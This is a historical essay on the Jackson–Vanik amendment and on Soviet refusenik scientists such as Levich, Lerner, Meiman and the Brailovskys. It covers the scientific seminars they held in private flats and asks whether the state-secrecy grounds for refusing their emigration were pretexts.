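Nixon and Kissinger thought private pressure worked better than a public law. In April 1973 Nixon told the Jewish leaders that a law would force Moscow to back down in front of the world and put his coming meetings with Brezhnev at risk. Kissinger feared that it would wreck a wider bargain that included Soviet restraint in the Middle East. The next year he told Brezhnev that it had been a mistake for the United States to involve itself in an internal Soviet matter, though he was trying to calm an angry host. After the trade agreement collapsed, Kissinger and others argued that the amendment had hurt the people it was meant to help. In 1995 The Christian Science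 Monitor judged that it had made the refuseniks pawns in relations between the two countries.

The emigration figures cannot show how many people would have left without the amendment. Critics can cite the fall of more than half between 1973 and 1975, but most of it came in 1974, before the amendment became law, and the October 1973 war in the Middle East may have deterred some people from moving to Israel. Supporters can cite the 1979 peak, when the amendment was fully in force, but Moscow had received no trade benefits for allowing it, and departures collapsed soon afterwards. Salitan's domestic explanation fits the same figures.

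The figures count against Brezhnev's claim that only about 15,000 people wanted to emigrate. He was evidently counting applications, which his officials made very difficult to submit.

The evidence is much better for the period before the law passed. The Politburo record ties the end of the tax directly to Jackson's bill. The Forward adds that Brezhnev raised the number of visas in 1973 partly in the hope of stalling the bill in Congress. In April 1973 Kissinger likewise told the Jewish leaders that the administration had already used the trade legislation "effectively to get the head tax repealed", but he objected to asking for more concessions.

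The amendment seems to have worked best as a threat, while Brezhnev still believed he could prevent it. Once it was law and the credits were capped, he had much less to gain by giving way. Even at its strongest, the threat did little for cleared scientists. The Politburo gave up a tax that brought in a few million roubles, but at the same meeting Brezhnev said to keep the specialists from leaving.

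### After the Soviet Union

The amendment remained in force after the Soviet Union dissolved. In September 1994 President Bill Clinton found Russia in full compliance, although it was still refusing several thousand people permission to leave on secrecy grounds. Most of them wanted only to travel temporarily, which the amendment did not protect.

Congress repealed the Jackson–Vanik amendment for Russia and Moldova in December 2012, after Russia joined the World Trade Organization. The same act imposed sanctions on Russian officials linked to the death in custody of Sergei Magnitsky, a tax adviser who had accused officials of fraud. In 2022 Congress ended normal tariff treatment for Russia and Belarus because of the invasion of Ukraine. As of 2025 the amendment still applied to Azerbaijan, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Tajikistan, Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan.

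## Refusenik scientists and what refusal did to their lives and work

Many of the specialists whom Brezhnev did not want to lose remained in the country for ten or fifteen years after applying to leave, but few worked in the fields they had trained for during that time. Chemistry World (1987) reported refuseniks' view that a scientist's career was ruined the day he first applied to emigrate, whatever his rank. Some institutes dismissed applicants the same day, and others kept them waiting for months.

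### Benjamin Levich

When Levich applied to emigrate in February 1972, he was the highest-ranking Soviet scientist to have done so. He had founded physicochemical hydrodynamics, the study of how moving fluids and chemical reactions affect each other. He headed the theoretical department of the Academy's Institute of Electrochemistry and held a chair at Moscow University.

Acrivos writes in *Benjamin G. Levich* that the university then abolished Levich's chair and the institute demoted him to a post in which he supervised nobody. (Other reports say he lost the institute job altogether.) Acrivos adds that almost all of Levich's colleagues found reasons to keep away from him, that Soviet journals declined his articles, and that censors cut his name out of the Western publications that circulated in the country, which was laborious because Western authors cited him often. The Jewish Telegraphic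 Agency's *Levich Denied Visa* reports that he also lost his places on five scientific committees and two editorial boards. OVIR gave "regime considerations" as its reason for refusing him.

His main income was now his stipend as a corresponding member of the Academy. In September 1973, Physics Today's *Some Soviet physicists continue emigration effort* reported a move to expel him from the Academy, which would have left him with no income and open to prosecution for "parasitism", the offence of living without an official job. The Academy did not expel him until he emigrated and lost his citizenship.

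The authorities also went after Levich's family. On 16 May 1973 his son Evgeny, a 25-year-old astrophysicist with a chronic bowel disease, was abducted in Moscow, and the army sent him to hard labour at a remote site in Siberia. Evgeny and his brother emigrated in 1975. Officials then indicated to their father that he could follow by the end of 1976, and for a year he made no public protest. Shindler reported in *Professor Benjamin Levich* that after that year officials told Levich the promise had been a mistake. He left in late 1978, after Senator Edward Kennedy had raised his case with Brezhnev.

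### Alexander Lerner

Lerner worked in control theory, the mathematics of steering machines and industrial processes. The Institute of Control Sciences' *Alexander Ya. Lerner* credits him as a founder of optimal control, which looks for the best way to bring a system to a desired state, such as the fastest. He ran the institute's department of large-scale systems. He had a five-room flat, a country house and two cars, and from 1960 the authorities let him accept about one foreign invitation in ten. By his own count, he had been abroad 26 times when he applied to emigrate in 1971.

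He lost his posts at once. The institute lists fourteen of his papers in *Automation and Remote Control*, the main Soviet journal in his field, and the last is from 1970.

OVIR refused Lerner an exit visa because of state secrets, although he had already travelled to France, Italy, Japan and the United States and returned. In February 1987 a Moscow newspaper said he would never leave because he was "a bearer of state and military secrets". About ten months later OVIR gave him a visa. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Ex-refusenik Lerner Arrives in Israel After 16-year Wait* reported his arrival in January 1988, when he was 74.

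His children suffered too. The authorities immediately dismissed his daughter Sonya from her postgraduate studies, though she left the country about two years later. His son Vladimir, a systems analyst, could not work in his field. He played the piano in a circus, worked as a carpenter and a driving instructor, and ended up repairing pinball machines.

Lerner claimed to have benefited. "For the first time in my life, I had no obligations at all," he told reporters in New York, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Esteemed Scientist Insists Every Jew Wants to Leave USSR*. He said he needed only paper, a pencil and "a little bit of a brain". This was probably true of a theorist with a finished career and many visiting foreign colleagues, but it can't have been true of Vladimir.

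### Victor and Irina Brailovsky

Irina Brailovsky (the Irma of Carr's article) had worked at the computer centre of Moscow State University, and OVIR insisted that she had learned secrets there. According to the Committee of Concerned Scientists, an American group that campaigned for refused colleagues, she kept presenting evidence against this claim. The committee's *Irina Brailovsky* (1997) describes the family's fifteen years of refusals.

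The refusals contradicted one another. The authorities would have let Victor go alone in 1976, but on another occasion OVIR refused him and their son Leonid because of Irina's secrets. Leonid was in danger of conscription. When he applied on his own, by then married, officials answered that dividing families was against Soviet policy.

The couple lived on odd jobs. Officers searched their flat, confiscated scientific papers and threatened to prosecute them for parasitism. Victor also edited the samizdat journal *Jews in the USSR*. The police arrested him on 13 November 1980, as diplomats gathered in Madrid to review the human rights promises of the 1975 Helsinki agreement. Time's *Killing the Spirit of Helsinki* connects the arrest with a press conference where he had announced a hunger strike by 140 refuseniks. Alexander Voronel, who had founded the journal and put his name on its cover,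 pointed out that the authorities had never charged him for the same work.

A court sentenced Victor Brailovsky to five years' exile in June 1981. Each month in jail counted as three months of exile, so the seven months he had already spent there reduced his sentence to three years and three months, which he served in Kazakhstan. The family reached Israel in September 1987, and both Brailovskys went back to research at Tel Aviv University.

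### Yuri Magarshak and two engineers

Less prominent refuseniks had much the same experience, with less attention from abroad. Yuri Magarshak, a theoretical physicist, headed a laboratory at the Leningrad Polytechnical Institute until the institute dismissed him. He supported himself as a lifeguard, and many of his colleagues were afraid to speak to him. Spector reports in *Refuseniks Celebrate New Triumphs, Face New Hurdles* that after eleven years as a refusenik, Magarshak was working as an assistant researcher in chemistry at New York University. The post was junior for a former laboratory head, but he was delighted to be able to work without thinking about anything else.

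Evgeny Yakir, a mechanical engineer, applied to emigrate in 1974, and OVIR refused him on the grounds that his work had been secret. He got permission thirteen years later, the Jewish Telegraphic Agency reported in *Six Long-term Refuseniks Get Permission to Emigrate* (1987). His father and uncle had been Red Army generals whom Stalin had killed in the purges. Roald Zelichonok, an electronics engineer in Leningrad, waited ten years, also for reasons of secrecy, and went to prison for teaching Hebrew in his flat. Towards the end of his wait, the authorities let his wife spend three months in the West for medical treatment, and she attended a scientific conference there in his place, according to the agency.

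### Shut out of science

Other penalties usually followed dismissal. A refused scientist could lose access to laboratories, computers and specialist libraries, and his place on expeditions. He might not be able to publish or attend conferences, even inside the Soviet Union. Many lost their doctoral degrees, and their colleagues could not always quote them. Chemistry World lists all these penalties but not how common each was, and the cases above suggest that they varied widely. Levich kept a desk and a stipend for nearly seven years, while Magarshak had neither.

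Refuseniks usually guarded against a parasitism charge by working as janitors or lift operators. Andrei Lifschitz, another engineer, worked as a janitor after his refusal in 1978. The electrical engineer Iosif Begun, whom OVIR had refused on secrecy grounds, taught Hebrew and published samizdat. In 1977 the authorities sentenced him to two years' exile for "a parasitic way of life". Two months after his release the police arrested him again for breaking Moscow's residence rules. In 1983 a court sentenced him to seven years' imprisonment and five of exile for anti-Soviet writings, as the Wende Museum's *The Wave of Arrests of Hebrew Teachers* recounts. The state evidently objected to his Hebrew lessons and writing from the start, and his unemployment gave it a simple first charge.

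Scientists outside Moscow were at greater risk. The chemist Yuri Tarnopolsky helped to organise a scientific seminar in Kharkov and a university for refuseniks' children, who had trouble getting into ordinary ones. In 1983 the police arrested him on a charge of slandering the Soviet order, and he was sentenced to three years in prison.

Sometimes the secrecy rules kept scientists from emigrating because of a parent's work. OVIR kept the Moscow zoologist Igor Uspensky waiting ten years because his mother, a plant biologist, had once worked on diseases of vegetables. He was on a list that Western scientists handed to a Soviet diplomat, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Western Scientists Asks Soviets to Release Jewish Scientists*.

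### The seminar in Voronel's flat

Voronel, an experimental physicist who studied critical phenomena (the behaviour of matter close to a change of state), saw that his refusenik colleagues most feared losing touch with science. His friend Mark Azbel, a solid-state theorist, called the danger "intellectual starvation". Voronel proposed that they meet regularly and explain their work to one another. Some activists thought this a distraction from the effort to emigrate. Voronel replied that refuseniks should first establish themselves as a group with normal living conditions, and leave the authorities to decide what to do about them.

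He went through the Russian criminal code with Valery Chalidze, a dissident physicist, and they found nothing in it that could prohibit scientific activity. In April 1972 eight people met in his flat for the first session of the seminar on collective phenomena, meaning problems in which many interacting parts behave as a whole. The members believed that similar methods would solve such problems in different fields, so they could discuss biology, linguistics and sociology along with physics. The group met weekly for about three hours and soon grew to more than twenty.

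The Wende Museum's *Seminars*, by the former refusenik Yuli Kosharovsky, draws on interviews with the seminar organisers. Azbel, who took over the seminar when Voronel emigrated in December 1974, announced when each session began and ended, and allowed only science in between. Afterwards his wife served tea and people talked about whatever they liked. He warned participants that the KGB was recording everything, so they discussed private matters by writing on children's "magic slates", plastic sheets that wipe clean when lifted.

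Lerner started another seminar that summer, on control systems and on mathematics in medicine and biology, and the Weizmann Institute in Israel received its minutes. Vitaly Rubin, the specialist in Chinese philosophy whose refusal Ivanov had defended, ran a humanities seminar that sometimes drew fifty to seventy people. Kosharovsky organised one for engineers, which lasted about two years.

The seminar kept its members in contact with current research, mainly because foreign scientists attended. Brailovsky recalled hearing six or seven Nobel laureates there. Arno Penzias travelled to Moscow in 1978, just after receiving the physics prize in Stockholm for discovering the cosmic microwave background. He repeated his Nobel lecture at the seminar and went home without visiting any of the Academy's institutes.

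The seminar could not replace a laboratory, however, and members could present only theoretical work. This suited Azbel and Lerner better than Voronel. The seminar did not aim at specialist results, because speakers had to be clear to people from other fields. Members also found other ways to keep working. By 1973 Azbel and Voronel held professorships at Tel Aviv University, and Moisei Gitterman, another physicist in the group, held one at Bar-Ilan University. They lectured by telephone from Moscow to graduate students in Israel, who listened to recordings.

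In June 1973 seven members of the group went on hunger strike for two weeks, timed for Brezhnev's visit to the United States. The KGB cut off their telephone, but it came back on after about an hour, which the strikers credited to furious callers from abroad. One of the seven received his exit visa during the strike, and two more received permission to leave within about three months. According to Dan Roginsky, one of those two, OVIR had formally refused them on grounds of secrecy.

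### The international session of 1974

The group then planned an international meeting at Voronel's flat for 1–5 July 1974, on applying physics and mathematics to other fields. More than thirty papers came from scientists in the Soviet Union, including Sakharov, and more than 120 from abroad. *Moscow's Unofficial Scientific Seminar, 1974* (A Chronicle of Current Events, 1974) lists the American biologist George Wald, the French mathematician Laurent Schwartz and the historian of science Thomas Kuhn among the foreign contributors.

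The dates of the meeting coincided with a visit to Moscow by Richard Nixon. Azbel maintained that this was an accident. The organisers had picked the summer holidays before the exact dates of the visit were announced, and then thought it unrealistic to ask the foreigners to change their plans. The KGB objected anyway, and Andropov described the meeting to his superiors as a "provocation" by the unemployed "Jewish nationalist" Azbel, according to Jewish Heroes. Azbel was unemployed because he had applied to emigrate.

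From early May the authorities cut off the participants' telephones and stopped their foreign mail. A KGB officer invited Voronel to renounce the "anti-Soviet seminar", and two days later he was under arrest. The Chronicle dates the first arrests to the middle of May, but Shindler's *Nixon in Moscow I* puts the arrests of Azbel and Brailovsky around the middle of June. The police found both men at Azbel's country house. The organisers were held without charge in different prisons in and around Moscow. An official at the Serpukhov prison said they were there "like birds in a cage".

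Police stood at the doors of the organisers' flats and did not let their wives out. They stopped Voronel's wife in the street, took her to a friend's flat and told her to stay there until the seminar was over, saying angry citizens might attack her at home. The government refused visas to the foreign participants. On 1 July the police detained several people on their way to the flat, and the meeting did not take place. The police began releasing the organisers on 4 July, after Nixon had left. That October TASS was still urging Western scientists to withdraw their support.

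The police never found a legal basis for stopping the seminar, which helps explain their methods. Eighteen members once arrived at Voronel's flat to find that the KGB had changed the lock while he was away, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Soviet Police Prevent Jewish Scientists from Holding Seminar*. After Brailovsky's arrest in 1980, police turned forty people away from his door, telling them there was a funeral and that the area was being fumigated.

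Between those two incidents the authorities were surprisingly tolerant. In April 1977, a month after Anatoly Shcharansky's arrest, ten American scientists attended a four-day session for the seminar's fifth anniversary. In April 1980 about sixty people, 24 of them from abroad, squeezed into Brailovsky's living room, and NZPA-Reuter's *Scientists defy Kremlin* reported no interference beyond the refusal of some visas. Brailovsky thought the government feared that closing the seminar would damage its scientific contacts with the West. Détente had collapsed by the end of 1980, so the government had less to lose. In 1981 three KGB officers came to Lerner's flat and told him his seminar was over. Brailovsky's seminar moved from flat to flat while he was in exile and revived in 1984 and 1985.

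### How many scientists

The most commonly available figure for the number of refusenik scientists is 239. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *State Secrecy Grounds for Denying Emigration Comes Under Scrutiny*, from November 1987, says that "about 239 Jewish scientists" had reportedly waited years for exit visas. It does not give a source for the number or define "scientist". Such a precise figure probably came from a campaign group's list of names, which would miss scientists unknown abroad.

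The count of 239 refusenik scientists came late, after some, including the Brailovskys, had already left. Zborovsky writes that 7,000 refuseniks gained the right to leave by the end of 1987. The count covers only Jews and may omit most engineers, who must have far outnumbered research scientists. It equals about 2 per cent of the roughly 11,000 refuseniks listed that year, but the longer list included spouses, children and parents, so scientists and their families made up a larger share.

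In an earlier study for the US Army's Russian Institute, *Soviet Dissident Scientists, 1966-78*, Brown (1979) collected from samizdat the names of more than 550 protesting scientists, many of whom were not trying to emigrate. Of the 164 whose ethnic origin he could establish, 120 were Jewish. Brown excluded most engineers, and his sources mentioned only those Jewish scientists who had both had trouble emigrating and protested about it.

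Several hundred research scientists were probably refuseniks at one time or another. The number who wanted to leave but never applied is unknown. Lev Karp, who lectured to the engineers' seminar, had worked in a technical post at the party's Central Committee. He was terrified of being refused on secrecy grounds and expected to wait several years before he could apply.

### What the state gained

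In 1934 the government detained Kapitsa to make use of him, and it bought him a laboratory. Forty years later it kept specialists from emigrating but took away their laboratories. If the government wanted to keep their skills, dismissing them defeated that purpose. The country lost Levich's teaching and Lerner's direction of his department, and it had specialists working as a lifeguard and a pinball mechanic.

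The policy kept these skills from Israel for a while. The Weizmann Institute held a post for Lerner for fifteen years, and he was past the normal retirement age when he took it up. That may have satisfied officials who complained of training engineers for Israel, but the policy did not fully succeed, given the lectures by telephone.

This was an odd way to protect secrets, because refuseniks met foreign physicists most weeks and could avoid KGB recording by writing on a magic slate. An employer had a better reason to remove someone from secret work once he had announced that he wanted to leave the country, but this does not explain abolishing a university chair or banning articles on the flow of liquids.

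Dismissal makes most sense as a warning to others. Everyone at an institute could see what had happened to a colleague who applied to emigrate, and people like Karp heeded the warning. But it did not deter everyone. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Benjamin Levich Dead at 69* credits Levich's application with encouraging other senior Jewish scientists to apply too.

Lerner spent part of his years of refusal designing an artificial heart. When he reached the Weizmann Institute and could work with polymer specialists, he learned that no suitable material for the pump had been invented yet. He might have learned this years earlier with a laboratory in Moscow.

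## How old were the secrets, and was secrecy a pretext?

Some of the people OVIR refused on secrecy grounds really had done weapons work. The Moscow mathematician Naum Meiman made classified calculations for the Soviet nuclear weapons programme in its early years, and he said so openly to foreign reporters, according to the Los Angeles Times' *One of the Cruelest Cases*. A list that refuseniks compiled of people kept from leaving because of secrets included workplaces so secret that they had no nameplate. Secrecy was therefore not always an excuse, but OVIR gave the same reason to Meiman and to people who said they had never seen a classified page, so the cases have to be judged separately.

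### The state's case

An official defending the system could have argued roughly as follows. A weapons scientist takes his knowledge with him when he leaves, and the state can't get it back. He may sincerely think it worthless and be wrong, because he saw only his own part of the programme. The people in charge know which old results are still in use but can't tell him without revealing more secrets. Small facts also add up. An engineer who knows which ministry runs his factory knows almost nothing useful, but a foreign intelligence service that questioned two hundred such engineers could map much of the defence industry.

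Soviet officials made parts of this argument. Ivanov told refuseniks in 1976 that a harmless field could become secret later. Shumilin, the deputy interior minister, met a large group of Moscow women refuseniks on 15 November 1978. According to A Chronicle of Current Events, he refused to show them the workplace reports on which OVIR had based its refusals. He said there was no maximum waiting period and never would be, and he implied that some people would never get out. But he also said that anyone who had waited more than five years deserved special consideration, which suggests that the secrets alone did not decide the matter.

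The argument is weak because it would justify any refusal. If only the state can judge what is sensitive, nobody outside it can show that it judged badly or lied.

### How to recognise a pretext

A stale secret is information the state still treats as secret although time, publication or technical progress has removed its value to a foreign government. A pretext is a reason that officials give while knowing it is not the real one. Evidence that a secret was stale does not show that secrecy was a pretext, because a nervous institute director could block an engineer over a stale secret in good faith.

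An outsider could still check several things without seeing the secret itself, starting with whether the applicant had ever had access to it. If not, there was nothing to protect. If so, it mattered how many years had passed since then and what kind of secret it was, because a production plan is out of date in a few years, while a plant's location matters for as long as the plant stands.

If colleagues with similar jobs at the same workplace had emigrated, its secrets can't have been a serious obstacle. Published work is another guide, because Soviet censors checked manuscripts for state secrets before journals could print them. Officials who also refused an applicant's wife or children had to explain how the family had come to know any secrets.

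Earlier trips abroad and changes in the official reason for refusal are also some evidence that secrecy was a pretext. Lerner had made 26 foreign trips before OVIR refused to let him emigrate, citing state secrets. The government had been willing to risk letting him travel, though he may still have known secrets, since it may have trusted him to come home and keep quiet.

### Naum Meiman

Meiman did his classified work for the physicist Lev Landau at the Institute for Physical Problems. In 1955 he moved to another institute and left secret work for good. He applied to emigrate to Israel in 1975, twenty years later, and was forced to retire. His daughter applied separately, because he feared that his own application would hurt her chances, and she left for the United States in 1976.

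In an open letter to Mikhail Gorbachev, which Physics Today printed in February 1986, Meiman described his calculations as "of a very auxiliary nature". He had done them more than thirty years earlier, before the Soviet Union had any computers. He told reporters that anyone with common sense, even without scientific training, could see that they could no longer be sensitive.

One could answer that the physics of nuclear weapons stays useful for a long time to a country that does not yet have them. The Americans would have learned nothing from calculations made in the early 1950s, but a new nuclear programme might have used them to save some work. This is the best defence of the refusal, though officials do not seem to have offered it to Meiman.

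Two people who knew the subject disagreed with the refusal. Sakharov assured the Federation of American Scientists in 1977 that Meiman had no information that anyone could classify as secret. Anatoly Alexandrov, the president of the Academy of Sciences, certified in 1976 that Meiman held no classified information, according to New Voices' *The Man They Said They'd Never Free* (2010). Alexandrov's opinion was harder for officials to dismiss than that of Sakharov, who was a dissident by then. Alexandrov had directed the Institute for Physical Problems between Kapitsa's removal and return, which covers most of the period when Meiman could have worked there on the bomb. New Voices published its account long afterwards and drew largely on Meiman's family and supporters, but Meiman's 1986 letter also mentions an official certificate that he had done no sensitive work after 1955.

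The refusal to let Meiman's second wife, Inna Kitrosskaya, leave is even harder to defend. She taught English and married him in 1981, 26 years after he had stopped doing secret work. In 1983 doctors found a tumour near her spine, and clinics in Sweden, France, the United States and Israel offered to treat her. The couple asked Colonel Kuznetsov, the national head of emigration, to let her go with her mother, brother, son and grandchildren while Meiman stayed behind. Kuznetsov told her she could not leave because she had been married to Meiman too long and would be a security risk.

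In January 1987 the authorities let Meiman's wife go to Washington for treatment after all. She died there on 9 February, and they did not let him attend the funeral. If she had learned dangerous secrets from her husband, she could have repeated them in Washington, so the officials who had called her a security risk either did not believe it or had stopped believing it for no visible reason.

In 1980 the authorities told Meiman that he would never leave, but in January 1988 an official telephoned to say that he could. The Los Angeles Times' *Meiman Wins Kremlin’s OK to Emigrate, but Victory Is Hollow* reported that the secrecy objection had disappeared without explanation. The calculations had not changed, but all 100 American senators had written to Gorbachev on Meiman's behalf the previous autumn. He reached Israel in February 1988, 33 years after his last secret work.

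The first refusal, in 1975, may have been sincere, since an official who found the words "nuclear weapons" in a file had good reason to refuse without looking further. After Alexandrov's certificate, secrecy was very probably a pretext. The most likely motive for the later refusals was his work in the Moscow Helsinki Group, which Soviet dissidents founded in 1976 to monitor whether the government kept its human rights promises. By the time the group disbanded in 1982, he was the only member the authorities had not jailed or exiled.

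### Irina Brailovsky

The claim that Irina Brailovsky had overheard something secret is almost impossible to test, because it refers to no particular project or document. A university computer centre like hers could well have run calculations for military customers. The Committee of Concerned Scientists records that she submitted evidence against the claim, but she could not prove that she had never overheard a secret conversation.

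The authorities were willing to let Victor go without her in 1976, which makes little sense if she was dangerous. He had presumably been married to her while she worked at the centre, so he would have heard anything she let slip at home. By the reasoning Kuznetsov later applied to Inna Kitrosskaya, a teacher who married a retired mathematician in 1981, Victor was a far greater security risk than Kitrosskaya.

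At another time, OVIR used the secrecy argument against Victor and their son Leonid. It was a pretext, judging by how readily officials dropped it and picked it up again. It is unclear whether Irina herself ever heard any secrets. If she did, they were at least fifteen years old when the government let her leave.

### People without access to secrets

Officials first claimed that Viktor Nekipelov, a poet and another member of the Helsinki Group, knew secrets in July 1978, after ten months of giving other reasons for refusing to let him emigrate. They first told him, in September 1977, that there was nothing for him to do in Israel. The last reason they gave before secrecy was his son's army service, and the army had discharged his son in May.

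His claim that he never had access to secrets would not be enough on its own, but the order in which OVIR gave its reasons supports it. He knew no secrets in July 1978 that he had not known the previous September, and if an employer had certified that he held secrets, the certificate would have been in his file from the start. OVIR raised secrecy only after its other objections had run out, which makes this one of the clearest cases of pretext in the record.

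Karl Warmbrand's case is nearly as clear. He was a 68-year-old German in Tashkent who had fled the Nazis to the Soviet Union in 1939 and been convicted there of crossing the border illegally. His brother and three sisters were living in Israel and West Germany. OVIR refused him in 1977 without giving a reason. When he complained, Uzbekistan's interior minister cited security grounds. Neither Warmbrand nor his wife had ever done secret work, according to the Chronicle, and the KGB would hardly have cleared a foreign refugee with that conviction.

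The mathematician Alexander Ioffe taught at the Moscow Automobile and Road Institute from 1972 to 1976, when he applied to emigrate and the institute demoted him. According to a chronology by Kosharovsky and Wurtman, he had never had access to classified information. In May 1987 OVIR told him that his refusal would stand until 1993, again without giving a reason. Ivanov and Shumilin had both insisted that nobody could fix a term, but OVIR fixed one for Ioffe that would end seventeen years after he applied.

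Sergei Ruzer's case is less clear. OVIR refused him in June 1978. Colonel Fadeyev, the head of the Moscow office, looked embarrassed and said he understood Ruzer's complaint, but would not give the reason for the refusal. In November Shumilin told Ruzer that his last employer, the Centre for Scientific Organization of Labour in the Chemical Industry, had objected. The centre studied how chemical plants organised their work and might have known which ones made military products, so its director could have objected honestly. He could also have been over-cautious or vindictive. Fadeyev's embarrassment suggests that OVIR thought the objection was weak but passed it on anyway.

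Officials could quickly approve the emigration of a scientist with a more sensitive background when they wanted him gone. Sergei Polikanov, a nuclear physicist and Lenin Prize winner at Dubna, hoped to spend a year at CERN with his wife and daughter. In 1976 the authorities offered to send him alone, and he declined. Their offer suggests that they worried about whether he would return and were not much concerned about what he might tell the physicists in Geneva. In July 1978 he joined the Helsinki Group, and that summer he wrote to Brezhnev that he wanted to emigrate to any capitalist country. On 7 September Fadeyev told him he could go. Dubna was an international centre, so Polikanov may have known few secrets, but being a nuclear physicist evidently did not by itself prevent him from leaving.

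### The list of workplaces

Anatoly Shcharansky, later known in Israel as Natan Sharansky, was a computer specialist who applied to emigrate in 1973. Time's *The Shcharansky Trial* reported that OVIR refused him because he had supposedly learned state secrets at an oil and gas company. He interpreted for refuseniks and dissidents who wanted to speak to foreign reporters, and he joined the Helsinki Group. The KGB arrested him in March 1977, and he stood trial for treason in 1978.

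The main evidence for the espionage charge was a set of lists of refuseniks. According to A Chronicle of Current Events' *Shcharansky. Indictment, July 1978 (50.4-2)* (1978), activists had for years kept a list giving each person's name, town, dates of application and refusal, and the official reason for the refusal. By 1978 it had about 800 names. The activists read it over the telephone to supporters abroad and did not hide it from anyone.

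In the autumn of 1976 some of them proposed a separate list of people refused because of secrets, with their workplaces. They reasoned that if an officially open institute was doing secret work, Western firms should not be selling it advanced equipment, and if it was not, the refusals had no basis. The government would have found it awkward to admit either.

Dina Beilina compiled the new list from February 1977. It had about 70 names on three typed pages. It named an institute's director only if he was a well-known scientist who could travel, so that foreign colleagues could write to him. She sent the manuscript out for typing through a doctor named Lipavsky, a friend of many refuseniks. In March 1977 he published a letter in *Izvestiya* denouncing them and confessing to being a spy. He gave the KGB evidence against Shcharansky, who had taken no part in preparing the new list, according to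 the Chronicle.

According to the indictment, Shcharansky had sent the West information on 1,300 people who held state secrets, and on the location, ministry and security rating of 200 enterprises. These numbers are hard to match with the refuseniks' lists, which, according to the Chronicle, did not give security ratings. The prosecutors may have added up several lists, including ones that Jewish organisations kept abroad.

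One of the supposed recipients was Robert Toth, the Los Angeles Times correspondent in Moscow. The indictment called him an agent of American military intelligence, which he denied. He had published an article headed "Soviet Union Indirectly Reveals Centres of Secret Work". This was a problem for the prosecution because OVIR confirmed that an institute did secret work whenever it refused a man because of his job there. Anyone who collected enough refusals would have a list of secret institutes.

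The court heard the espionage evidence in closed session. A Chronicle of Current Events' *Shcharansky Trial, Jul ’78 (50.4-3)* (1978) reports that none of the documents before the court bore a "secret" stamp and that nobody read out any of the lists. A specialist's report stated that the facts in the lists "are, taken together, State Secrets". The argument that small facts can add up to a secret has some force here, because a reliable list of 200 defence enterprises would have interested any foreign intelligence service, and some of the institutes on Beilina's list were secret.

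But the list would have been useful to a spy only if the refusals were genuine. If OVIR was also refusing people from workplaces that held no secrets, the list would have misled foreign analysts. The prosecution therefore had to assume that the refusals were genuine, which was what the activists had set out to test. One witness, Pyotr Adamsky of Vilnius, told the closed court that he had brought a list of local refuseniks to Moscow, where he heard that such lists would go abroad to show that security refusals were fictitious.

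OVIR's own behaviour also counts against the charge. If each refusal gave away part of a state secret, its inspectors had been giving the secret away for years to people who met foreign reporters. They could have stopped by telling everyone that their departure was "inexpedient", as they already told many applicants. Beilina, herself a long-standing refusenik, had compiled the list and presumably remembered much of it. Yet in March 1978, four months before the trial, the authorities proposed that she leave the Soviet Union immediately, which no government would do if it seriously believed she could describe its defence industry from memory.

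The transcript in the Bukovsky Archive's *Shcharansky's upcoming trial* (2018) shows that Andropov briefed the Politburo on the case on 22 June. On 14 July the court sentenced Shcharansky to 13 years, the first three in prison and the rest in strict-regime camps, and another court sentenced the spy Filatov to death. The next day Pravda's *Shcharanskii Convicted of Espionage* (1978) compared the two men. Filatov had taken large sums in foreign currency and gold coins. The prosecution's evidence of Shcharansky's earnings was about 500 foreign-currency roubles in transfers from England and Switzerland, all before the spring of 1974. Shcharansky went free in a prisoner exchange with the West in February 1986.

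The trial also made it dangerous to check whether people from the same workplace got the same answer. That required collecting names and employers, as Beilina had done, and the state had now shown that it would call this espionage. This may be why the surviving accounts of individual cases include so little about what happened to the applicant's colleagues.

### How long should a secret last?

By the mid-1980s many refuseniks were asking for a time limit on secrecy refusals and had stopped arguing about whether they knew secrets. On 20 February 1986, 142 of them appealed to the Communist Party congress for a maximum wait of five years. A year later twelve leading activists in Moscow began a campaign for a limit of three to five years. In March 1987, 27 former prisoners asked the government to put secrecy refusals in writing and to state when each would expire.

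In November 1987 seventy scientists from twelve countries met in Brussels at a symposium of the International Federation of Scientists for Soviet Refuseniks. Victor Brailovsky, who had been in Israel for two months, was the guest of honour. He and Irina warned that secrets might keep many scientists in the Soviet Union forever, despite Gorbachev's reforms, Carr reported. In a resolution, the scientists asked Moscow to pass a law defining national security and how knowing state secrets affects a person's rights. They proposed that no one should have to wait more than a year after last having access to secrets, and that scientists should know the limit before they began secret work, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency.

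The table shows when each proposal would have allowed Meiman and Irina Brailovsky to leave. Meiman last had access to secrets in 1955. For Brailovsky, the table uses the latest plausible date, 1972, the year she applied to emigrate. The two Moscow proposals do not say whether the wait would run from the last access or from the application, so Meiman has two possible dates for each.

| Proposal | Longest wait | Meiman | Irina Brailovsky |
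|---|---|---|---|
| Senator Jackson, 1974 | 3 years from last access | 1958 | 1975 |
| 142 refuseniks, 1986 | 5 years | 1960 or 1980 | 1977 |
| 12 Moscow activists, 1987 | 3 to 5 years | 1958–60 or 1978–80 | 1975–77 |
| Brussels meeting, 1987 | 1 year from last access | 1956 | 1973 |

The exact number of years would have made little difference to Brailovsky and Meiman, since even the longest limit would have let her leave ten years earlier and him at least eight. It would have mattered more to someone who had just left a missile design bureau. A year seems short for him, because a missile can stay in service for a decade or more and knowledge of its weaknesses stays useful to an enemy, though five years seems long for a typist. The refuseniks may have chosen five because the authorities could accept that figure, which Shumilin had already mentioned in 1978. The Soviet parliament enacted a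 five-year limit in 1991.

Many refuseniks waited with no end date. A fixed limit of any length would have ended these waits. In November 1986 the Moscow activist Victor Fulmacht asked Gorbachev to reconsider his "lifelong refusal" and was refused a third time. In February 1987 a Moscow newspaper named eight people, including Lerner and Slepak, who would not get visas because of secrecy. That May the government appointed Pyotr Demichev, a former culture minister, to head a commission to review secrecy refusals. The commission had not yet discussed any cases, and refuseniks suspected that it never would.

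### The Moscow symposium

On 23 November 1987 more than a hundred refuseniks crowded into a two-room flat in Moscow for their own meeting on secrecy, with foreign reporters present. In workshops, they discussed the Soviet rules on emigration and compared them with those of other countries. Many said they had never had access to classified material. One of the organisers, Pavel Abramovich, was an electronics engineer who had lost his job in 1971 and had been a refusenik for sixteen years. He was compiling a second volume on state secrecy, containing more than sixty articles, which he hoped to publish in the West.

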